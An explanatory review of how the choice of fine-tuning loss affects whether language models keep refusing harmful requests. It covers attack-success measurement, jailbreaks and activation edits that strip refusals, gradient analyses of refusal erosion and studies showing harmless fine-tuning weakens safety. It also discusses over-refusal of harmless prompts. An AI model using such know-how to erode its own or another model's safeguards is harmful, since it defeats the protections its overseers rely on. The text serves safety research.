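# Does the Training Loss Used in Fine-Tuning Affect a Language Model's Safety?

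## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular task. It minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the targets in the training data. Developers can use different losses for the same task, and they normally choose between them by how well the finished model performs it. The choice may also change how safely the model behaves, especially whether it still refuses harmful requests, but task scores don't measure this.

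Suppose a company wants a chat model to tutor school mathematics. It starts with a model whose developer has already trained it to refuse dangerous requests, fine-tunes it on ten thousand problems with worked solutions using each of three losses, and releases the version that solves the most test problems. The company doesn't check whether that version still refuses dangerous requests. Yet *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that harmless training data can weaken refusals, to a degree that depends on the prompts in the data. Research on losses can omit the same check. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) ranked four losses on data-to-text generation, summarisation, translation and dialogue, using scores that measure the quality of the output text but not whether the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

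### How a chat model learns to refuse, and how later training changes it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To produce an answer, the model draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

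Training on very large amounts of text makes a model good at continuing text, including harmful text. Alignment training comes afterwards, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that earn a high predicted reward. One result is that the model refuses harmful requests. When asked for bomb instructions, for example, an aligned model gives high probability to an opening such as "I can't help with that". This behaviour depends on the same parameters that later fine-tuning will adjust, which is why even fine-tuning on mathematics could disturb it.

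Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on fixed example answers. Knowledge distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, usually a larger one. If the teacher supplies written answers, distillation amounts to SFT on the teacher's text. The teacher can also supply soft targets, meaning its full probability distribution over the next token, so the student learns the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative.

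Training methods also differ in where the training text comes from. Off-policy training uses text from people, the teacher or any other outside source. On-policy training uses text that the student has just generated, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position in it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, argue for on-policy training because a deployed student must continue its own partial answers. A student trained only on flawless partial answers may handle its own early mistakes badly, so that errors build up.

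### The losses

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ for an answer of $n$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities of a model with parameters $\theta$. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for SFT, is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(y)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A correct token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula uses only the probability of the correct token. Since probabilities add up to one, raising that probability lowers the total for the wrong tokens, but the loss does not depend on how that total is divided among them.

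With soft targets, the loss compares two whole distributions. Let $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ be the teacher's and the student's probability for token $v$ at some position, and let $V$ be the vocabulary. The two common measures are forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_{v\in V}p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_{v\in V}p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}.$$

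Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises a student that gives low probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it penalises a student that gives high probability to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely. The two can rank the same students differently. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Student A gives them 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, while student B gives each a third. Forward KL is 1.24 for A and 0.32 for B, so B scores better. Reverse KL is 0.58 for A and 0.68 for B, so A scores better. Wen and colleagues call the typical failures mode averaging (a student so spread out that it captures none of the teacher's preferred answers) and mode collapsing (a student that learns only one or a few of them).

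Cross-entropy fits into the same family: it equals forward KL against a teacher that puts all its probability on the one correct token.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a compromise that treats teacher and student alike. It compares each of them with their average, $m(v)=\tfrac12 p_T(v)+\tfrac12 p_S(v)$:

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_{v\in V}p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{m(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_{v\in V}p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{m(v)}.$$

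KL divergence in either direction can grow without limit when one distribution assigns almost no probability to a token that the other favours. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) stays bounded because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which always includes half of each.

All three are measures at a single position, and a distillation loss averages them over a text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the whole objective in a form that keeps the writer of the text apart from the measure of distance:

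$$L_{\text{distil}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_t\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $\rho$ is the model that generates the answers, and $D_t$ is forward KL, reverse KL or another divergence at position $t$. Distillation is off-policy when $\rho$ is the teacher and on-policy when $\rho$ is the student. Reverse KL is usually used with on-policy text and forward KL with off-policy text, though the formula doesn't require this.

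A KL penalty uses the same mathematics for another purpose. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, the reference $p_{\text{ref}}$, and charges the model for moving away from it:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is any task loss, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}})$ averages $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own probabilities, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues write the term with a minus sign because they maximise a reward; in a loss, which training minimises, it has to be a plus.

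Two further losses learn from pairs of answers, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with one formula:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model, compared with the reference copy, shifts probability towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

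Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drops the reference copy and adds a comparison to ordinary SFT:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=L_{\text{CE}}(y^+)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}.$$

$P(y)$ is the model's average probability per token for the answer, $P(y)=\exp(-L_{\text{CE}}(y))$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the comparison term. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) motivate this term in *ORPO* with a pilot experiment. They trained a small model with cross-entropy on only the preferred answers and tracked the probability of the rejected answers, which the model never saw in training. That probability rose almost in parallel with that of the preferred answers.

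### Measuring refusals

Researchers test safety by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting how often it complies. Some send the requests as they stand. Others wrap them in a jailbreak, a rewording or an added string meant to get round the refusal. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so an automated judge usually decides: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with written instructions. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the judge is a function $J$ that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With $N$ requests $q_i$ and replies $r_i$, the attack success rate (ASR) is

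$$\text{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(r_i;q_i).$$

If the judge counts 26 successes on 520 requests, the ASR is 5%. Lower is safer.

The judge only approximates what the researchers mean by harm, and judges differ. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight judges to score the same replies from two Llama chat models under one jailbreak. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier rated the older model as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another rated the newer model as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The first author's own labels gave the two models similar rates, 4.2% and 5.0%.

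Part of the spread comes from different criteria for a successful attack. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car. A search for refusal phrases counts that reply as a successful attack, but a judge that looks for plausible harm may not. Some of the spread comes from errors, as when a classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The cutoff also matters. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. In *MUSE* (2026), two language models judged the same 190 items and agreed on 83.7%, yet one found compliance in 12.1% and the other in 4.7%. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.23 among seven judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

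ASR is still useful, especially for detecting large differences. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges scored a second attack, which removes refusal by editing the model's internal activity, at least 58 points above the jailbreak. A gap that large would remain under a different judge, but a gap of two or three points may not. Rates from different papers are hard to compare reliably in any case, because a valid comparison, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, requires both numbers to estimate the same quantity and to estimate it well. Comparisons within one paper, using the same requests and the same judge, are much safer, though the judge can still make more mistakes on some kinds of replies than on others. Wan and colleagues' HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks that human labelers identified for the newer model, and most of those misses involved misinformation.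 If fine-tuning changes the style or subject of a model's replies, the judge's error rate could change too.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, reveals this problem. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts false refusals on the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest test set. The two measures can rank losses in opposite orders. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares forward KL, reverse KL and an equal mixture of both on one small model. Forward KL did best on all three tests of harmfulness and worst on both tests of over-refusal, while the mixture did the reverse. The combined scores of the three losses were within one point of each other.

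### Three readings of the question

Whether the loss affects safety can mean at least three things, and a study may answer one of them and leave the others open.

1. Does safety change when the loss changes and everything else stays the same?
2. Do two losses still differ in safety once both models do the task equally well?
3. Where safety differs, did the loss cause it, or another part of the training recipe?

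The recipe is the loss and everything else the developer chooses for training: the data, the prompt format, the source of the text, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the length of training.

Changing only the loss is hard because some losses need data that others cannot use. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six fine-tuning methods and describes the data as fixed. But DPO and ORPO require rejected answers, and the team used unsafe replies for these, which plain SFT never saw. If the ORPO model then refuses more, the cause may be the formula or the examples of what to avoid. The paper's printed formulas also omit the reference copy from DPO and the odds from ORPO, and they give the KL penalty a minus sign that would reward drift, so it is not certain which losses the team ran. Adding a correctly signed KL penalty to SFT is a cleaner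 test because it needs no new examples.

Equal utility, meaning equal performance on the task, matters because a loss that barely changes the model can look safe simply by leaving its refusals intact. The useful comparison for the tutoring company is between two models that solve the same number of problems but differ in how many harmful requests they comply with. Such pairs are plausible. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, students trained with forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy regardless of which model wrote the text and which of two learning rates was used. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points; at the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14. Those benchmarks test general ability, not refusal, so the result shows only that models with similar task scores can have very different side effects.

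It also shows why the cause needs its own test, since the learning rate caused the harm while the loss stayed the same. The prompt format can matter as much. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled a small Gemma model on harmless instructions with a fixed, equal mix of cross-entropy and forward KL. The model's ASR on one benchmark reached 51% with the chat template (the special tokens that mark user and assistant turns), compared with 19% without it.

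Testing every combination of loss and text source separates their effects. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) does this for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, by testing both directions of KL on both on-policy and off-policy text. On-policy distillation has a reputation for producing low entropy, but the paper found that this comes mainly from the reverse KL usually paired with it. The text source had an effect two to three times smaller, in the opposite direction. A safety study that compared only the usual pairings could likewise attribute an effect of the loss to the text source.

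Even in a crossed design, one learning rate does not suit every loss. In Piskorz and colleagues' runs, accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending heavily on the learning rate, while accuracy with forward KL hardly changed. A comparison at a single rate can therefore test one loss at its best rate and another at its worst. Tuning the rate for each loss, or reporting results at several rates, is fairer.

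## Theory: why a loss built for utility could weaken refusals

The tutoring company's loss is an average over ten thousand mathematics problems. Two models that give the same probabilities on those problems get the same loss, even if one refuses every dangerous request and the other refuses none. Because all prompts share the network's parameters, an update that makes "Sure" a more likely opening after an algebra question also changes, to some degree, the probabilities of the model's opening words after a request for bomb instructions. The loss neither measures nor corrects that change.

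So refusals are free to move. How far they move, and which way, depends on the update, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, sets out a formula that separates the causes. It works with logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. After one small training step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities of the first token after some other prompt $x'$ change by

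$$\Delta\log p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training prompt. The neural tangent kernel, $K$, is a matrix that measures how strongly a change at $x$ carries over to $x'$ through the shared parameters, and $A$ converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes $K$ as a similarity between two examples and $G$ as the source of the change's energy and direction. For a given model and training text, the loss affects this expression only through $G$.

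Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extend the formula from single tokens to the probability that a whole answer is safe. They find that the effect of a training step is also multiplied by $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's current probability of finishing with a safe answer. This factor is 0.25 at $s=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $s=0.99$, so an otherwise identical step has about 25 times as much effect on an uncertain refusal as on a nearly certain one. Early tokens also have more weight than late ones, which fits the finding that refusal depends on the first few tokens.

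### The gradient of each loss

The gradient has one entry per token, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that token's logit $z_v$ increases. Training moves each logit opposite to the sign of its entry, so a logit with a negative entry goes up.

For softmax probabilities, $\partial p_S(u)/\partial z_v=p_S(u)\,(\mathbf 1[u=v]-p_S(v))$, where $\mathbf 1[u=v]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy at one position is $-\log p_S(y)$, and the chain rule gives $p_S(v)-\mathbf 1[v=y]$. In forward KL only the part $-\sum_u p_T(u)\log p_S(u)$ depends on the student. Its derivative is $-\sum_u p_T(u)(\mathbf 1[u=v]-p_S(v))$, which simplifies to $p_S(v)-p_T(v)$ because the teacher's probabilities add up to one. Reverse KL takes a little more work, since the student's probabilities appear both as weights and inside the logarithm. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation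 for Language Models* (2026) gives the derivation for both directions of KL. With $R$ for the value of reverse KL at that position, the three results are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross-entropy:}\quad & p_S(v)-\mathbf 1[v=y]\\
\text{forward KL:}\quad & p_S(v)-p_T(v)\\
\text{reverse KL:}\quad & p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}-R\right].
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a harmless prompt has three possible first tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" and "The", and "Sure" is correct. The reverse KL between the student and teacher below is about 0.032.

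| | Sure | Sorry | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Forward KL gradient | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reverse KL gradient | −0.111 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

All three losses raise "Sure" and lower the other two tokens. Cross-entropy pushes hardest on every token, but its push is about four times as large as the others' on "Sure" and only 1.5 to 2 times as large on "Sorry". A developer could cancel the difference in overall size by choosing a smaller learning rate for cross-entropy. When each row is scaled so that the push on "Sure" is 0.1, cross-entropy has the weakest push against "Sorry", at 0.025, compared with 0.05 for forward KL and 0.059 for reverse KL.

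That reversal happens because each loss divides the downward push differently. Cross-entropy divides it in proportion to the student's probabilities, so most of it falls on "The". Forward KL divides it by the gap between student and teacher, which is the same for both tokens. Reverse KL also depends on the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, which is 2 for "Sorry". *LEAF-OPD* (2026) states that reverse KL lowers a token's probability only if $\log(p_S/p_T)$ exceeds $R$. "Sorry" meets this condition, since its log ratio is 0.69 and $R$ is 0.032.

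The ranking depends on the numbers in this example. If the teacher's probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, both KL losses would raise the probability of "Sorry", while cross-entropy with "Sure" as the correct token would still lower it. The prompt in the example is harmless, so lowering the probability of "Sorry" there is an improvement. Whether the model also becomes less likely to refuse dangerous requests depends on $K$, which can't be calculated from this one prompt.

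### From one step to a full training run

Even with $K$ in hand, the first step could mislead. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the observation that safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in parameter space. In a model with billions of parameters, an update for an unrelated task should be almost perpendicular to those directions, which suggests that training on mathematics is safe. Their explanation for why it often isn't safe is that the path bends. Write $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the parameters, $\nabla g$ for how that gradient changes from place to place, and $\theta^*$ for the starting parameters. After training for a short time $t$,

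$$\theta(t)-\theta^*\approx-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term can avoid the sensitive directions completely while the second moves directly into them. Movement into those directions then grows with $t^2$, and since the damage grows with the square of the movement, Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. At that rate, doubling the length of a short run multiplies the damage by sixteen. The exponent is somewhat uncertain, because their theorem on damage allows an error that grows with the cube of the total movement. That error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. The bending into the sensitive directions doesn't depend on the exact rate.

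Both $g$ and $\nabla g$ come from the loss, so two losses that produce identical first steps could still produce different updates later. Nobody has tested that here. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on seven datasets, and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm. With LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only small added matrices, the overlap did not clearly separate them. They did not measure the curvature term because computing it takes too much compute, so the experiments support the idea of sensitive directions more than the idea of a bending path.

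Studies also disagree about how much the initial gradient explains. A common explanation is that a small subset of harmless examples does the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning on examples with the most conflicting gradients, examples with the least conflicting gradients, and a random selection, and found comparable damage from all three. Springer and colleagues, by contrast, found that 100 examples selected by gradient matching did roughly as much harm as openly harmful data, while a random 100 from the same source did less. The disagreement is unresolved, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* shows that checking gradients before training can miss the danger.

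Huang and colleagues offer another reason why harmless data could weaken refusals. For SFT, $G$ is the model's prediction minus the target. They treat the target as a "driving force" from the data and the prediction as a "rebound force" away from the model's current behaviour. Data unrelated to safety should supply little driving force, leaving mainly the rebound, and their theory predicts a stronger rebound when the model's safe answers are all alike. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to varied styles, and then fine-tuned them on harmless general instructions. The models started at the same safety rate, but it fell faster in those trained on less varied safe answers.

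The result bears more on the earlier safety data than on the loss, which was cross-entropy throughout. Huang and colleagues describe it as evidence consistent with the theory, because the forces are too large to measure in a language model. The two forces are the two terms of a single difference, so they cancel and nothing changes when the target equals the model's own probabilities. Forward KL has the same form, which is one reason to expect less drift from soft targets close to the student's own predictions.

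### When cross-entropy and forward KL have the same aim

Cross-entropy and forward KL look very different in the table, but much of the difference disappears when the teacher writes the training text. Suppose the correct token is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. Then the average cross-entropy gradient is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_T}\big[p_S(v)-\mathbf 1[v=y]\big]=p_S(v)-p_T(v),$$

which is the forward KL gradient. In the example, the teacher draws "Sure" 70% of the time, "Sorry" 5% and "The" 25%. The corresponding gradients are $(-0.4,0.1,0.3)$, $(0.6,-0.9,0.3)$ and $(0.6,0.1,-0.7)$, and their weighted average is $(-0.1,0.05,0.05)$. The result extends to whole answers, because cross-entropy on text sampled from the teacher estimates the same sum of forward KL terms, position by position. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) puts it as an equivalence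 between minimising forward KL and maximising likelihood on teacher samples.

So training a student on sampled teacher text has the same average effect as training it on that teacher's soft targets, but with more noise. The noise can be large for a rare token. The entry for "Sorry" in the cross-entropy gradient is 0.1 in nineteen draws out of twenty and −0.9 in the other, so its average is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.22. Averaging over about 19 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, the same size as the average. A small dataset may not contain the rare token at all, and ten independent draws have a 60% chance of containing no "Sorry". Repeated passes over the same text make this worse because the student learns the particular draws instead of the underlying probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) mentions lower noise as one of several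 proposed explanations for why distillation works, and reports no consensus among them.

The equivalence holds only if answers are sampled at the teacher's own probabilities. One established method, which Wen and colleagues used as a baseline, instead trains the student on an answer found by beam search, which looks for a high-probability answer. If the answers it finds always open with "Sure", the training data never includes the "Sorry" to which the teacher gives 5% probability, and the average gradient stays at $(-0.4,0.1,0.3)$ however much data there is. Changing the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, also breaks the equivalence unless the sampled text and the soft targets use the same value.

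Training on human-written answers also changes the target. Cross-entropy then pulls the student towards the human writers' probabilities, and people who write solutions to algebra problems presumably never open with a refusal. Comparing SFT on human solutions with distillation from a teacher therefore varies both what the student is trained to imitate and the form of the loss.

Reverse KL has no such link to cross-entropy. It cannot use a single correct token as its target, because the formula would divide by the zero probability of every other token. Training on text sampled from the student also breaks the link. Cross-entropy on the student's own samples has an average gradient of $p_S(v)-p_S(v)=0$, so the student can learn only from the teacher's probabilities. Forward KL can still use student text, but it then compares the two models after partial answers the student wrote. Piskorz and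 colleagues point out that on-policy training normally treats the sampled text as fixed while computing an update, so on-policy reverse KL does not follow the full gradient of reverse KL over whole answers.

### Covering and seeking: opposite predictions for refusals

When a student can't reproduce its teacher exactly, forward and reverse KL tend to produce different compromises. Forward KL is mode-covering, which can lead to mode averaging. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) explains that it forces the student to spread out over everything the teacher supports. Reverse KL is mode-seeking, which can lead to mode collapse, because it lets the student settle on one answer that has high probability under the teacher. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) describes students trained with forward KL as diverse but potentially nonsensical, and those trained with reverse KL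 as less diverse but often specific and accurate.

For refusals, this could make either loss safer, depending on how often the teacher refuses. If the teacher refuses a borderline request 70% of the time, a mode-seeking student trained with reverse KL may learn to refuse always, while a covering student still sometimes complies. Reverse KL would then be the safer loss. But if the teacher refuses only 30% of the time, the mode-seeking student may stop refusing altogether, while the covering student still sometimes refuses. Testing only the most likely answer can also hide this difference, because a covering student with a 30% chance of complying may score as perfectly safe. Repeated sampling would reveal that it sometimes complies.

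Reverse KL can be slow to restore refusals that the student has lost, because the factor $p_S(v)$ in its gradient brings the gradient on a token close to zero when the student gives that token almost no probability. Suppose that after a harmful request, the student gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.001 and "Sure" the rest, while the teacher gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. The forward KL gradient on "Sorry" is −0.899, while the reverse KL gradient is about −0.009, roughly a hundredth as large. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as a matter of how fast the student learns within a finite budget, and does not claim that the lost token is impossible to learn.

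Reverse KL is also slow when the roles are swapped. If the student refuses with probability 0.999 and the teacher complies with probability 0.9, the gradient is again only about 0.009. Reverse KL could therefore leave a lost refusal unrepaired, or it could protect a firm refusal from a permissive teacher. Both cases require harmful requests in the training data. Training on mathematics problems alone applies no direct gradient to the answer after a harmful request, and can affect that answer only through $K$.

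### What constraints on safety can guarantee

A developer can add a constraint to fine-tuning to help preserve safety. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse two kinds in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, both with cross-entropy as the task loss. They measure safety as a gap $G_s$, which is the model's cross-entropy on the original safety data minus the lowest value any model could reach. The capability gap $G_f$ is defined the same way for the task.

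One approach mixes safety examples into the training. The original safety data may be secret, so the developer uses a substitute and minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the substitute. Chen and colleagues show that the safety gap at the minimum is at most of the order of $1/\lambda$, plus terms for how far the substitute's prompts and answers differ from the originals. With $\lambda=0$, which is ordinary fine-tuning, $1/\lambda$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound on capability is

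$$G_f\le\lambda\sum_{x}\hat D(x)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big),$$

where the sum runs over prompts that occur in both datasets, $\hat D(x)$ is the frequency of the prompt in the safety data, and $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the answers that the safety data and the task data call for.

The trade-off in this analysis is fundamental only where the two datasets give different answers to the same prompt, which is more encouraging than the paper's title. A dataset of mathematics problems shares no prompts with a dataset of requests for bomb instructions, so the sum is empty and the bound on the capability gap is zero. In theory, a model could reach the best possible task loss and still keep its refusals.

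That conclusion depends on the proof's assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the network can represent the desired answers for each dataset, but the proof compares the trained model with a spliced one that gives task answers to task prompts and safe answers to everything else. The network must be able to represent that model too, and a small student might not. They also state an upper bound on log-probabilities, which always holds because a probability can't exceed one. The proof needs a lower bound, so that no relevant answer has a probability close to zero. Finally, the theorems apply when the loss has been fully minimised, whereas real fine-tuning stops after a few epochs.

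The other approach uses no safety data and keeps the parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the aligned model. If the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance in that region, the safety gap can grow by at most $L_s\varepsilon$. The proof assumes nothing about the task loss, so the bound holds for forward KL, reverse KL or any other loss, provided the model stays inside the region. A loss can therefore worsen this guarantee only by moving the parameters further from the aligned model.

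Staying close to the aligned model limits the gain in utility. A companion theorem guarantees an improvement on the task of at least $\|g_f\|^2/(2L_f')$, where $g_f$ is the task gradient at the aligned model and $L_f'$ bounds how quickly that gradient can change. The theorem as printed doesn't include the size of the region, $\varepsilon$, but its proof needs a step of length $\|g_f\|/L_f'$ to obtain the full gain, so the guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ is at least that large.

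Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the theory, but they did not measure refusals. The team trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, treated Orca as the safety data, and measured "safety" as cross-entropy on 20,000 Orca examples. A substitute dataset whose answers also came from GPT-4 preserved this measure better than one with the same prompts and answers from an older model. Code data, which has little in common with Orca's prompts, gave the smallest capability gap. The limit on parameters kept the safety gap small but reduced capability more. Refusals may behave the same way, but these experiments only measured how much a model forgets one set of ordinary instructions while learning another.

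### The counter-argument from a shared minimum

A sceptic could accept every gradient above and still doubt that the choice of loss matters much. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence all reach zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so training has the same target with each loss, though it approaches that target differently. On this view, the data and the size of the steps should matter more.

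In a toy model with one harmless training prompt $x$ and one harmful prompt $x'$, the sceptic is right if $K$ is a fixed number for each pair of prompts. Suppose every step moves the logits at $x'$ by one fifth as much as those at $x$. The total movement at $x'$ is then one fifth of the total at $x$, whatever sequence of gradients produced it. Suppose also that the model starts with a 90% probability of "Sorry" at $x'$ and 5% for each of the other two tokens. Training at $x$ from the student's probabilities in the table to the teacher's then lowers the probability of "Sorry" at $x'$ to 88.7%. The result is the same for forward and reverse KL, and for any learning rate small enough for training to converge.

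Cross-entropy on the single correct token "Sure" differs even here, because it has no minimum at any finite setting of the logits. Raising the probability of "Sure" always lowers the loss. If training continues until "Sure" reaches 99%, refusal at the harmful prompt falls to about 86%. The argument from a shared minimum therefore applies to the divergences between a student and one teacher, and to cross-entropy on ample text sampled from that teacher, but not to the comparison between soft targets and fixed correct answers.

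Real training also violates the conditions of the small model. It may stop before the losses converge, and reverse KL can converge slowly. The student may be too weak to match the teacher, and then mode-covering and mode-seeking losses lead to different endpoints. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that forward and reverse KL have fundamentally different dynamics when the vocabulary is very large and the capacity gap is wide. $K$ also changes as the parameters change, so two training runs that reach the same probabilities on mathematics can end with different parameters and different refusals.

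Piskorz and colleagues' forward KL students provide a partial test, because they had similar task accuracy at both learning rates but very different side effects. In the small model, students that converged equally would have had equal side effects, so these runs must have broken at least one of the model's conditions. In a finer sweep on an arithmetic task, forgetting increased steadily as the learning rate rose from the lower rate to six times that rate. At the lower rate, 85–90% of parameters stayed practically unchanged, compared with 52–60% at the higher one. This fits the idea that side effects grow with distance from the original model.

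The sceptic is right that the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the direction of KL did. A developer who raises the rate because a loss is training poorly could therefore cause forgetting that has little to do with the loss. But the sceptic is wrong to extend the point to utility, where the direction of KL did matter. These runs included neither a test of refusals nor cross-entropy on fixed human answers, the case in which the losses have different minima.

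## Before-and-after studies of cross-entropy fine-tuning

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals comes from simple before-and-after comparisons. Researchers take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, measure how often it still complies, fine-tune it with cross-entropy, and measure again with the same requests and the same judge. The difference estimates the effect of the whole training recipe on that model. This design needs only one training run, and the fine-tuning resembles what a company like the tutoring firm would do.

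### The 2023 experiments

Later work usually starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta publishes, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through an online service without access to the weights. Their harmless data included Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with answers. They also attached an image encoder to Llama and trained the combined model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images.

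Each training example consists of a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user message and a target answer. The loss is cross-entropy on the answer. The formula printed in the paper sums the loss over the answer's tokens instead of averaging it, so a long answer counts for more than a short one.

To measure safety, the team wrote a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5. For each dataset, the team used the same system prompt before and after training. The prompt varied between datasets, so the starting rates differ slightly.

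| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

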